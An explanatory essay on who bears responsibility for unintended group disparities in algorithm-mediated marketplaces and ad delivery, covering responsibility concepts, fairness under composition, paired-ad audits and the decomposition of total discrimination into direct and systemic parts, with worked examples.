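# Locating responsibility for harms that no part of an AI-mediated system intends

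## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Online services increasingly use algorithms to match strangers, such as a householder with a plumber or a recruiter with an applicant. Sometimes one group of people fares worse than others on such a service, although nobody intended this and no single part of the service looks faulty. The harm comes from how ordinary behaviour and ordinary software combine. Political theorists, lawyers, economists and computer scientists have asked who should answer for such harms and how to stop them, but they often use the same words in different senses. A small fictional case helps to distinguish these senses.

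Suppose customers book plumbers through a home-repair marketplace's website and rate each job out of five stars. The plumbers belong to two groups, A and B, and do equally good work. Group A's plumbers get five stars on 90 per cent of their jobs and group B's on 87 per cent; every other rating is a four. Over time the averages settle near 4.90 and 4.87. A ranking algorithm sorts the plumbers by average rating, without using group as an input. New customers, who know none of the plumbers, mostly book someone near the top of the list, so group B earns less.

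How much less depends on how quickly customers' attention falls off down the page. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, worked through a similar case in which three men and three women apply for a software job. The men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77 per cent of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts the men in the top three places. Singh and Joachims assume, as search engineers commonly do, that the applicant in position *j* gets attention in proportion to 1/log(1 + *j*). With logarithms to base 2, the six places are worth 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36, so the men average 0.71 and the women 0.39. The women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower, but they get 45 per cent less exposure. (The paper gives 30 per cent, which seems to be the difference between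 the two averages.) If six plumbers are ranked in the same order, group B's three receive about 36 per cent of the attention, and a similar share of the income if bookings follow attention.

In a real marketplace, when each plumber has only a few dozen reviews, luck would move individuals up and down, and some of group B would rank above some of group A. The shortfall would then be smaller than 45 per cent, and it would grow as plumbers gathered more reviews and their averages became more stable.

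Each part of the marketplace has a respectable defence. The customer who gave four stars has rated one plumber, perhaps honestly, and a three-point difference shows up only across hundreds of ratings. Most customers may not contribute to it at all. Singh and Joachims remark in a footnote that bias among 3 per cent of employers could account for the whole advantage in their example, and the same arithmetic holds for the plumbers. The engineer who wrote the ranking rule can point out that it ignores group and can cite the Probability Ranking Principle, a decades-old rule of search design under which sorting by likely relevance serves the user best. Someone with a leaking pipe sensibly calls the plumber with the highest rating. Routine quality checks may find nothing wrong either. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on hiring software, reviews evidence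 that a ranker can score well overall on standard measures of ranking quality while systematically pushing one group down.

Workers on real platforms describe something similar. In *Beyond Disruption*, Ticona, Mateescu and Rosenblat's study of domestic work and ride-hailing, workers with marginalised identities said that common features such as rating systems left them with inequitable conditions. A low rating can also lead to penalties or to automatic deactivation without a clear route of appeal, according to *Resilience through resistance*, a paper on how platforms control workers through algorithms. On location-based platforms, 19 per cent of taxi drivers and 15 per cent of delivery workers have had an account deactivated, though not necessarily because of ratings.

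### The system and the gap

The marketplace is an *AI-mediated system*, meaning a set of people, algorithms and rules that together produce an outcome, in which at least one algorithm decides who sees, meets or receives an offer from whom. The customers are part of the system, so a search for the source of a harm should include them. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) object to the common phrase "accountable algorithms" because it draws attention away from the system in which people use the algorithm. They note that studies of bail algorithms can miss inequities in the surrounding system. An auditor who examined only the marketplace's sorting rule would make the same mistake and approve the rule.

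A *component* is any part whose behaviour one can describe separately, such as a group of users, a ranking model, a rating form or a price rule. How finely to divide a system into components is a choice. The same customers often both book and rate, but booking and rating affect the outcome differently, so it is useful to treat them as two components. The *platform* is the firm that runs the system and can change its rules, not the website.

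A *disparity* is a difference in average outcomes between groups, whatever its cause, so one can measure it without blaming anyone. *How sharing is the "sharing economy"?*, a study of 97 Airbnb markets, reports the overall gap in hosts' revenue by gender and ethnicity without trying to isolate the part that comes from guests choosing hosts by sex or skin colour. Part of the gap reflects who already owned good housing. The paper argues that researchers should not "control away" such inequalities, because turning existing wealth into new income may be Airbnb's largest effect on inequality. Most research on Airbnb has instead tried to isolate guests' behaviour. Both approaches are defensible, but they answer different questions, so a reader who finds two very different figures for "the gap" should first check what each one measures.

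### Intending, foreseeing and causing

A person intends a harm by aiming at it or by using it as a means to something else. A person who merely foresees a harm expects it as a side effect and goes ahead. A person can also cause a harm without intending or foreseeing it, as most of the marketplace's customers do. One of these customers might mark group B down out of contempt, and so intend a slight, without any idea of how a missing star affects next month's bookings.

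The platform's position can change while its software stays the same. On launch day the firm merely causes the shortfall. Once an analyst has compared earnings by group and reported the result to management, the firm foresees the shortfall in every later month. Criminal liability usually depends on this kind of difference in state of mind. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, describe the mental element in criminal law as intention, recklessness or knowledge. For moral responsibility they ask whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, a wider test that includes people who did not look. Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that an executive need not have predicted a particular subordinate's lapse, because some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official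 should expect them and take precautions. Uneven ratings seem to be a good candidate for such a pattern, and a firm that opened a marketplace today would find it hard to claim that it had not expected them.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Porter and colleagues start from four senses of "responsibility" that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished: being a cause, having a role with duties, being legally liable and being morally responsible. For harms like group B's, the duty that matters most is the duty to repair the harm, so the four senses become causing the harm, being to blame for it, being legally liable for it and having a duty to repair it.

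Something is *causally* responsible for an outcome if it is a cause of it, even if it is not the only cause or the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition passes if it belongs to a group of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, and the others would not suffice without it. In the marketplace, uneven rating, the sorting rule and the habit of booking from the top are together enough to produce the gap. All three pass the test because the gap does not arise if any one of them is removed. A single withheld star can pass too. The test is deliberately easy to pass, and it determines only whether something is a cause, without assigning shares of responsibility.

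To be *blameworthy*, a person must also have had a real choice, must have been able to foresee the result, and must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that others can expect. To be *liable in law* is to face a legal penalty or a duty to pay compensation. In the common-law tort of negligence, for example, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A person or firm can be liable without being blameworthy. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, product law can make a firm pay without proof of carelessness, and discrimination law can apply to a neutral rule because it affects groups unequally.

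Blame and liability concern what someone has done, whereas being *charged with repair* is a forward-looking duty to correct a harm and keep it from recurring. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. For example, if the marketplace hires a new head of ranking, closing last year's shortfall becomes her job even though she had no part in causing it. Thompson proposes that organisations create such posts deliberately, an idea he calls "prospective design responsibility". Under his proposal, investigators separate structural defects from individual errors, and the organisation then names people to monitor the structure and correct it. If those people neglect the task, it is clear who is to blame for the next failure.

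Confusing these meanings does practical damage. Causing a harm is necessary for blame and usually for liability, but it is not sufficient for either, and people tend to hear a statement about cause as an accusation. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. An investigation of the marketplace that named customers as a cause could likewise be misread as blaming them. The ranking algorithm can be responsible only in the sense of being a cause. Cooper and colleagues, who include the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, repeat her comparison from the 1990s between blaming a computer and blaming the bullet in a shooting.

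### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome when many people each contributed a little. Thompson (1980) introduced the phrase to political theory in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He observed that many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, which makes it hard to ascribe the result to any of them. The usual responses are to hold either the person at the top or the whole body responsible. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to ask what each person caused and willed. In his later article he conceded that this approach has a limit, because the harm may still exceed the sum of every individual's fair portion of blame. Group B's loss is an example, since the missing stars add up to a trivial total when counted as faults, but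 the lost income is not trivial.

Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. In Cooper and colleagues' account of her analysis, the problem arises at several levels at once. Companies make software without any one person in charge of every decision; separate teams write separate modules; programs depend on other programs; and hardware can fail in ways that look like faults in the code. Machine learning involves still more people, because developers now build on ready-made models that are themselves the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through such borrowed parts as a solvable technical problem.

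Nearly all the hands in that account belong to professionals, but in the marketplace most belong to customers, whom no manager directs. Some definitions of the problem therefore fit the marketplace poorly. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, say that the problem occurs when one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but none of the individuals. Customers who have never met are hardly a collective, so Thompson's looser definition, which refers to the difficulty of assigning responsibility, fits better.

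A *responsibility gap* appears to be something different. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. The manufacturer is responsible when a machine departs from its specification, and the operator is responsible when it works as the manual describes. Learning machines upset this division because they change their own rules while in use. In Matthias's example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

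In the problem of many hands, many people controlled their own small acts, and the difficulty is connecting those acts to the harm. In a responsibility gap, the harmful act itself is supposed to be outside everyone's control. The marketplace as described has no responsibility gap, since any engineer can say in advance what a sorting rule will do with a rating of 4.87. If the firm replaced the rule with a model that kept retraining itself on customers' clicks, the marketplace might have both problems.

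Writers do not always distinguish the responsibility gap from the problem of many hands. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that "responsibility gap" and "responsibility void" are used both for autonomous machines and for groups whose members are not individually responsible. In *Uncovering the Gap*, Llorca Albareda (2024) argues that the machine version is not a separate problem, because an AI system that can bear responsibility as a moral agent should be understood as we understand responsible collectives, and one that cannot is a case of many hands. He may be right about the philosophy, but the two names are still useful to an investigator, because "many hands" points to missing knowledge of who contributed what and "responsibility gap" points to missing control. Others dispute whether the gap matters. The positions surveyed in *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) range from fatalism,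 which holds that nothing can close the gap, to deflationism, which holds that existing institutions can absorb it. AI agents may sharpen the dispute, since an agent may have no human operator to turn to, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out.

### Why most of the evidence comes from platforms

Harms that no part of a system intends occur in many settings, but researchers know most about discrimination on platforms. One reason is that platforms record outcomes. A marketplace stores who appeared where on the list, who got the booking and what rating followed, whereas there is no record of the customers an ordinary plumber loses. Outsiders can also run experiments, for example by sending matched requests under different names. *No matter what the name, we're all the same?*, a paper on ridesharing, tabulates many such studies. In one, Black riders faced more cancellations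 and longer waits. In another, on a ridesharing service, drivers accepted German passengers more often than Turkish ones.

Platforms also change their rules on known dates, so researchers can compare the weeks before and after a firm starts to hide photographs or alters its rating form. Institutions that change slowly rarely allow such comparisons.

Finally, economists have rival theories of discrimination that make different predictions. If customers undervalue a group's workers out of dislike, more information about a worker should help that worker little, but if they are guessing from beliefs about the group, it should help a good deal. *The Global Platform Economy*, a study of online freelancers, uses platform records to test this. It uses a regression to relate freelancers' pay to the usual wage in their country, and to estimate whether experience, good feedback and skill tests raise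 pay more for people from low-wage countries. If they do, clients had probably been relying on stereotypes that evidence can displace.

Most of this research concerns rented rooms and shared rides, so applying it to plumbers relies partly on analogy. Records also leave out people who gave up on a platform or never joined it.

### The order of work

Someone who has to deal with a gap like group B's faces six tasks.

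1. **Locate.** Find out whether the gap comes from one component or only from the combination.
2. **Measure.** Estimate how much each stage contributes, from the rating to the place on the list to the booking.
3. **Diagnose.** Find out why customers rate the two groups differently.
4. **Assign.** Decide who is blameworthy, who is liable and who must repair the harm.
5. **Change.** Alter the rules, the information on display or the way the system matches people.
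6. **Check.** See whether the gap has closed, and whether it has reappeared somewhere else.

The order is a default and can change. A firm that knows its customers' ratings are uneven can stop sorting by tiny differences in them long before anyone has decided who was at fault. Blame is harder to settle early, because a fair judgement about the customers, the engineers or the firm depends on what each did and could have known.

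## Testing whether the harm comes from one part or from the combination

Checking a system's parts one at a time may not reveal the source of a gap, because a system built from fair components can still be unfair. Dwork and Ilvento (2019) proved this in *Fairness Under Composition*. They start from *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are alike for the purpose of a task have similar chances of each outcome. Each task has its own measure of likeness, so two people may be equally qualified for a job but differ greatly in how likely they are to buy cosmetics.

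Their running example is online advertising, and a small auction shows the problem. Two advertisers compete for one space on each user's screen, and the highest bid wins. An employer bids 1.0 for every user. A cosmetics company bids 0.5 for men and 1.5 for women, because women are more likely to buy its products. The employer wins only the men's screens, so only men see the job ad. Yet the employer bids the same for everyone, the cosmetics company's bids reflect a difference relevant to selling cosmetics, and the auction rule does not depend on sex.

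The bids need not differ by much. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) describes an advertiser that bids 1 + ε for men and 1 − ε for women against a rival's flat bid of 1. However small ε is, the advertiser reaches only men. An investigator might reasonably dismiss a 1 per cent difference in bids, although here it determines who sees which ad.

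Dwork and Ilvento's proof also covers partial skews, which are the usual kind because real bids vary from user to user. Suppose the cosmetics company bids for a given person with probability *p*, the employer bids with probability *q*, and the cosmetics ad wins whenever both bid. The job ad then reaches that person with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. If *q* is 0.8 for everyone, and *p* is 0.1 for one applicant and 0.6 for another who is equally qualified, their chances of seeing the job ad are 0.72 and 0.32. Leaving aside trivial cases, under any rule for choosing the winner, even a random one, there are advertisers who are fair separately but produce an unfair result together. The theorem does not show that every combination fails, though Dwork and Ilvento think that failures are common in practice.

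One could object that the cosmetics company's bids are themselves unfair. Dwork and Ilvento concede that it is debatable whether advertisers of household goods may fairly pay more to reach women. Someone who thinks this is unfair will trace the missing job ads to a single source, the cosmetics company. Whether every part is fair therefore depends on the standard applied to each, which an investigator should state before testing.

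Unfairness can also arise without any competition. Suppose that half of group A's students are certain to get into any college they apply to and the other half have a chance of 0.5, while every student in group B has a chance of 0.75. The groups' average chances are equal at each college. If everyone applies to two colleges, 93.75 per cent of group B get at least one place, but only 87.5 per cent of group A do. Individual students' chances are now closer together than they were at a single college, so whether the combination seems to make things worse or better depends on whether we compare group averages or individuals.

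### Correcting one component can be enough

Dwork and Ilvento also show that components which look unfair can combine into a fair system, so an investigator need not make every part fair to make the result fairer. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) provide a recent example in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They studied systems that answer questions in three steps: a retriever fetches documents, a reranker picks the most useful ones, and a language model writes an answer from them. Each test question had two correct answers, a man and a woman, and the right reply was "both". They measured disparity as how much more often the system named only the man than only the woman, or the reverse.

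Park and colleagues changed only the reranker, training a separate version for each of nine topics. The average size of the gap fell from 1.69 to 0.83 percentage points on one set of questions and from 1.56 to 0.94 on an independent set, with no loss of accuracy. But the reranker was not the only source of the gap. On the first set, the retrieved documents favoured the woman on eight of the nine topics, while the finished answers favoured the man on four. The language model evidently shifted the answers itself, and the new rerankers offset part of that shift. Reducing a harm by changing one part of a system therefore does not show that the part caused it.

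### How advertisement delivery produces skew

The auction with the cosmetics company simplifies a real dispute. Researchers found that Google showed an ad for the Barrett Group, a career-coaching service, more often to simulated men than to simulated women. Google suggested that other advertisers might have been paying more to reach women. Nasr and Tschantz (2019), in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, call such a result "emergent discrimination" because each advertiser's choices can look reasonable on their own.

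Advertising platforms do not simply pick the highest bid. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Meta, the owner of Facebook, gives each competing ad a total value:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The quality score rates the ad's text and pictures. The advertiser chooses the audience, the budget and the content, and may cap its bids. Meta's software usually places the individual bids, and it computes the action rate and quality score without showing them to the advertiser. Users influence the result because the predictions draw on their past behaviour, and rival advertisers determine the total that an ad must beat.

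Equal bids can therefore produce unequal delivery. Suppose an employer bids $10 per click for everyone, the quality score is 0.05, and the software predicts that 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women will click. The ad's total value is 0.25 for men and 0.15 for women. A rival ad with a total value of 0.20 for both sexes would win every auction for women and none for men. Delivery could also be unequal with equal predictions if rivals bid more for women. An audit has to separate the effect of the platform's predictions from the effect of competition from other advertisers.

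Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, investigated the competition among advertisers. They worked with a website that ran a Facebook ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries, aimed at all adults. Facebook showed the ad 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28 per cent more often to men. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45 per cent.

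Lambrecht and Tucker then considered possible explanations for the gap. Women clicked on 0.167 per cent of impressions and men on 0.131 per cent, so women were not less interested. Women were also more active than men on Facebook, so they were not scarce there. The gap was no larger in countries where women had less education or took less part in the labour market.

The remaining explanation was price. The advertiser paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, but this doesn't rule out a difference in price. The maximum bid was the same for everyone, so the ad would have lost the more expensive auctions for women, and the advertiser's records don't include prices for lost auctions. Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook recommended for each group and found that women cost more to reach, especially at the ages where the ad's shortfall among women was largest. This is good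 evidence that competition contributed, but it doesn't exclude a contribution from Facebook's predictions, which the researchers could not see.

### Paired-ad audits

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, isolated the platform's effect on who sees an ad. They ran pairs of ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and changed only the content. Both ads faced the same competition and the same mix of people online, so any difference in who saw them must have come from how the platform treated their content. The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads.

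They first tested competition alone by running identical ads with daily budgets between $1 and $50. The audience was more than 55 per cent men at the lowest budgets and less than 45 per cent men at high ones, which supports Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation. They then kept the budget fixed and compared an ad for bodybuilding with one for cosmetics. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75 per cent men, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90 per cent women. Adding the headline and text to a blank ad changed the audience little, but adding the picture changed it a great deal.

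Two further experiments showed that users' reactions to these particular ads were not the cause. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although click rates had not changed significantly. They also made pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a white square though the file still held the image data. Among all US users, the audience was 58 per cent men for the invisible "masculine" pictures and 44 per cent men for the invisible "feminine" ones. Facebook's software was apparently classifying the images and selecting audiences accordingly.

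Realistic job ads showed the same pattern. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs. Facebook did not report race, so Ali and colleagues used public voter records from North Carolina to build an audience of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. They then inferred viewers' race from Facebook's report of where people saw the ad.

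These figures are out of date because the platform has changed. They also do not show how skewed ordinary job ads were, because the researchers chose ads that they expected to show a skew. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) reports that a follow-up study could not explain the skew in job ads by recipients' qualifications, which answers the objection that the platform was merely finding qualified people. It also reports that other audits extended the findings to education and politics.

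Recent audits have applied the design to new targets. Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the same ad in two campaigns, with and without the correction system that Meta introduced after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, so that any difference would come from the correction alone. *Into the Unknown* (2026) moves from test ads to an active campaign promoting resources for small-business owners. A skew does not prove that a model is faulty because, as the paper notes, skewed delivery can improve an ad's performance even when the predictions are perfectly accurate, if groups engage with ads at different rates.

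Paired ads can miss harms that come from a combination of parts. Suppose an auditor placed ads for a lumberjack and a nurse in the auction with the cosmetics company, bidding 1.0 for everyone on each. Both ads would reach only men, so the comparison would show no difference and the auditor might conclude that nothing was wrong. Paired ads are designed to remove the effect of competition, so they test only one component. To test the whole system, the auditor must also check who saw each ad.

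### Running the tests on the marketplace

The same reasoning gives a procedure for the plumbers' marketplace. The investigator first lists the components, which are the customers who rate, the rating form, the sorting rule and the customers who book. The investigator then tests each one alone, tests the whole system, and finally replaces one component at a time.

To test a component alone, the investigator gives it standard inputs and looks only at what it does with them. The two groups' five-star rates are 87 and 90 per cent, a ratio of 0.97. That easily passes the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The sorting rule passes because it ignores group. The firm can also test customers by shuffling the list for a small share of searches. Suppose it finds that they book the two groups equally often from the same position.

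The system as a whole fails the test, although each part passes. Group B's 45 per cent shortfall in attention gives a ratio of 0.55, well below four-fifths.

The firm can then replace components to find out how the gap arises. Attention becomes equal if the firm shuffles the list, or if it keeps the sorting rule but treats ratings of 4.87 and 4.90 as tied and breaks ties at random. When several replacements each close the gap, the harm depends on the combination. If the ranking software had instead been demoting group B directly, correcting the ratings would not have helped, and only replacing the software would have closed the gap.

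Replacing one part at a time can mislead when either of two parts is enough to produce a gap. Suppose that some customers also avoid plumbers with group B names. Shuffling the list now leaves a gap because of those customers, and hiding the names leaves one because of the ranking. Someone who tried only single changes might conclude that neither part mattered much. Testing the changes together avoids this mistake. Four components, each in its original or replaced form, give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the marketplace, which is too many for most firms to run live. Some are easy to simulate by replaying old searches, but replays can't be used to learn how customers would react to a different list.

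The replacement should also be neutral, such as a shuffled list. A ranker that deliberately raises group B may be a good repair, but it gives poor evidence about the source of a gap because it could cancel one that began elsewhere, as Park and colleagues' rerankers partly did.

A firm can run these tests more directly than outsiders can. Ali and colleagues had to infer how Facebook's image classifier behaved from nearly invisible pictures, while Facebook could have switched the classifier off for a sample of auctions.

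### Ways to get a false answer

Small samples are the most common problem. If an ad reaches 100 people and half are men, the 99 per cent confidence interval that Ali and colleagues use runs from about 38 to 62 per cent for the share of men. With 10,000 people it runs from about 49 to 51. By the same standard, even with about 1,500 ratings per group, the marketplace would detect a difference between 87 and 90 per cent only about half the time. It would need more ratings than that to do as well in practice, because several ratings of the same plumber are not independent.

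Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds make this worse because they raise false alarms in small groups and miss real differences in large ones. His alternative adapts the statistical test to the size of the group and identifies a "no-power zone" where there is too little data to reveal unfairness. The test is inconclusive for groups in that zone, so they have not passed it.

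Auditors often lack data on race and infer it, for instance from surname and location, which adds another error. If the inference puts 20 per cent of each group's members in the other group, a true gap of 10 percentage points between groups of equal size shrinks to 6, and the auditor needs almost three times as much data to detect it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann show that ignoring such errors makes audits miss real skew, mainly when the sample or the skew is small. They propose a correction that uses error rates from a population whose demographics are known. In other settings, inference can also overstate a disparity, as it sometimes did in a study of Uber riders that they cite, though inferred race could still help to show the disparity's direction.

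For the marketplace, the right group label also depends on the question being tested. If customers respond to a plumber's name and photograph, the group they perceive matters more than the one the plumber would report. Airbnb, for example, asks people to judge users' race from names and photographs when it measures discrimination.

Auditing only the model is a mistake that more data will not fix. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that publishing Facebook's code would probably have revealed an algorithm for minimising advertisers' costs, with nothing to warn a regulator that women would see fewer ads for science careers. Women saw fewer of them because other advertisers would pay more to reach women. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the system is "insufficient to safely draw either positive or negative conclusions" about the system's fairness.

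Even a test of the whole system can miss a harm if it averages over too much. In Park and colleagues' system, some topics favoured men and others women, so the signed average was close to zero although few topics were balanced. Dwork and Ilvento describe a less visible case, in which an employer notices that its job ad reaches too few women and raises its bids for all women. The ad now reaches as many women as men, so a check by sex shows parity. But a household-goods company still outbids the employer for new mothers, so all the additional women reached are without young children. If the employer is not allowed to record who is a parent, it cannot run the check that would show this remaining gap.

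## Measuring how much each stage contributes

An investigator who has traced a harm to a combination of components still has to estimate how much each one contributes. One figure for the whole process is not enough, because gaps at different stages can offset one another. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5 per cent of the people who registered and 49.8 per cent of those who got jobs, which is not a significant disparity. Its stage-by-stage analysis, however, found five disparities. The ratio between the sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, both below the four-fifths threshold, and men's and women's salaries differed within 15 of 20 sectors.

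Ratios like these show where a gap appears, but not whether it began there or earlier, or whether equally good candidates fared differently.

### Total, direct and systemic discrimination

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) separates the discrimination a decision adds from the discrimination that arose elsewhere. It takes one decision, such as a customer's choice of plumber, and defines three quantities. *Total discrimination* is the difference in outcomes between equally qualified members of two groups. *Direct discrimination* is the difference in outcomes between members with identical records, whom the decider can tell apart only by group. (European law uses the same term for a legal category.) *Systemic discrimination* is the rest of the total, and it arises when discrimination elsewhere has left equally qualified people with different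 records.

To see how the parts add up, suppose the marketplace now marks each plumber's rating only as high or not high. The two groups still do equally good work, but fewer of group B's plumbers have a high rating, and customers treat the groups slightly differently even when the ratings match.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plumbers with a high rating | 60% | 40% |
| Hiring rate with a high rating | 50% | 45% |
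| Hiring rate without one | 20% | 18% |
| Overall hiring rate | 38.0% | 28.8% |

The last row is calculated from the others: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38.0, and 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 18 = 28.8. Since the plumbers are equally good, the whole gap of 9.2 percentage points is total discrimination.

To split it, let *f*(A, *r*) be the share of group A's plumbers who have record *r*, and let *h*(A, *r*) be the rate at which customers hire group A plumbers with that record. The sums run over all possible records, of which there are two here.

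total = Σ *f*(A, *r*) *h*(A, *r*) − Σ *f*(B, *r*) *h*(B, *r*)

direct = Σ *f*(A, *r*) [*h*(A, *r*) − *h*(B, *r*)]

systemic = Σ [*f*(A, *r*) − *f*(B, *r*)] *h*(B, *r*)

The direct part is the penalty for belonging to group B, averaged over group A's mix of ratings: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 points. It may come from customers' tastes or beliefs, which the formula does not distinguish. The systemic part is the difference in ratings, weighted by the hiring rates group B faces: 0.2 × 45 − 0.2 × 18 = 5.4 points.

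An investigator could equally average the penalty over group B's ratings and value the difference in ratings at group A's hiring rates. The direct part is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 points and the systemic part 0.2 × 50 − 0.2 × 20 = 6.0. The two answers differ because a high rating raises a plumber's hiring rate by 30 points in group A but only 27 in group B. Multiplying that 3-point difference by the 20-point difference in ratings gives 0.6 points, which the earlier split counts as direct and this one as systemic. Neither split is more correct, and Bohren and colleagues also give the average of the two, here 3.5 and 5.7. An investigator should report that between 35 and 41 per cent of the gap is direct.

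Economists have used similar arithmetic for decades to split wage gaps into a part that education and experience explain and an unexplained remainder, and they have often counted only the remainder as discrimination. Bohren and colleagues count the difference in records as discrimination too, but only because they compare equally qualified people. If group A's plumbers did better work, some of the difference in ratings would be deserved, so the method needs a measure of quality that does not come from the ratings, such as how often a plumber has to return to fix the same fault.

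### Choosing who counts as equally qualified

Bohren and colleagues use an invented example about bowel cancer screening to show how much depends on this choice. A nurse takes down a patient's history, and a doctor reads the file and decides whether to recommend a test. Three economists study the doctor's decision. The first gives doctors identical files for white and Black patients and finds that they recommend the test slightly less often to white patients. The second has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that doctors recommend the test slightly more often to white patients, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares patients with the same actual cancer status and finds that doctors recommend the test far more often to white patients. This gap is larger because Black patients in the example have had less contact with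 doctors, so they know less about their parents' illnesses.

All three economists are right. The first measures only what the doctor does with the file, the second adds what the nurse does, and the third adds the family's earlier dealings with medicine. Bohren and colleagues call each person's starting point the *reference qualification*, and the total excludes discrimination before that point. When the marketplace investigator compares plumbers who do equally good work, the total includes uneven ratings but not any unfairness in who got a good apprenticeship. Comparing plumbers who had equal ability before training would include that unfairness too. The total would probably be larger, and more of it would be outside the platform's control.

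The effects in the example also go in opposite directions. The doctor seems to know that nurses' notes favour white patients and partly corrects for it, so the first economist finds discrimination against white patients even though the overall process disadvantages Black patients.

### The iterated audit

Paired ads, and the matched job applications that economists send to employers, estimate only direct discrimination, because the researcher makes the records identical. To measure the systemic part as well, Bohren and colleagues propose an *iterated audit*, which estimates both direct discrimination at each stage and how the result of the earlier stage changes treatment at the later one. Adding up the direct estimates would not be enough, since a small bias in awarding internships could matter a lot if employers insist on internships, and not at all if they ignore them.

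Two methods can supply the second ingredient. In the *constructive* version, the researcher estimates the effect of each possible earlier result separately, which works when there are few possible results, such as having a previous job or not. In the *experimental* version, the researcher produces the records that each group would actually have, shows them to real deciders under different names, and compares the decisions. This version suits written material, where there are too many possible records to test one by one.

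In their October 2024 manuscript, Bohren and colleagues report a field experiment for each version. The first concerned race in two successive rounds of hiring. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters had sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. (They use "systemic" for patterns in how whole companies treat names, which Bohren and colleagues would call direct discrimination.) The gap was widest in the motor trade, so Bohren and colleagues applied for entry-level sales jobs at five companies there, including the car-parts chain AutoZone. They sent four applications to each vacancy, about 1,000 in total, with white or Black names and with or without one previous job in the trade.

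| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back rate, no experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| Call-back rate, one previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

Experienced applicants therefore faced much less direct discrimination, but Black applicants had a worse chance of gaining experience. How much worse depends on how often call-backs lead to job offers and how many vacancies there are. Bohren and colleagues surveyed 107 hiring managers, who said that 55 per cent of call-backs led to an offer for applicants without experience and 71 per cent for those with it. They also counted local vacancies and found a median of eight per place.

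A rough calculation that treats each vacancy as an independent chance of a first job shows why the number of vacancies matters. With one vacancy, 14 per cent of white and 7 per cent of Black applicants would get a job, so hardly anyone of either race has experience in the second round. With eight, the figures are 70 and 45 per cent. With 40, nearly everyone gets a job and the difference shrinks to about 5 percentage points. Consistent with this, Bohren and colleagues found that systemic discrimination was largest where vacancies were neither scarce nor plentiful. At the median number of vacancies, it made up nearly half of total discrimination in the second round.

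That half is less firm than the call-back rates. No applicant, real or fictitious, went through both rounds, so the link between them is calculated from several estimates. It is also sensitive to the choice of weights. Experience added about 5 points to the call-back rate for white names and 14 for Black names, so the same shortage of experience appears to reduce call-backs far more when the rates for Black applicants are used. The estimated difference between those effects, 8.3 points, is itself uncertain, with a standard error of 4.4. The experiment also covered a sector that the researchers chose for its large gap, so the result does not describe American hiring in general.

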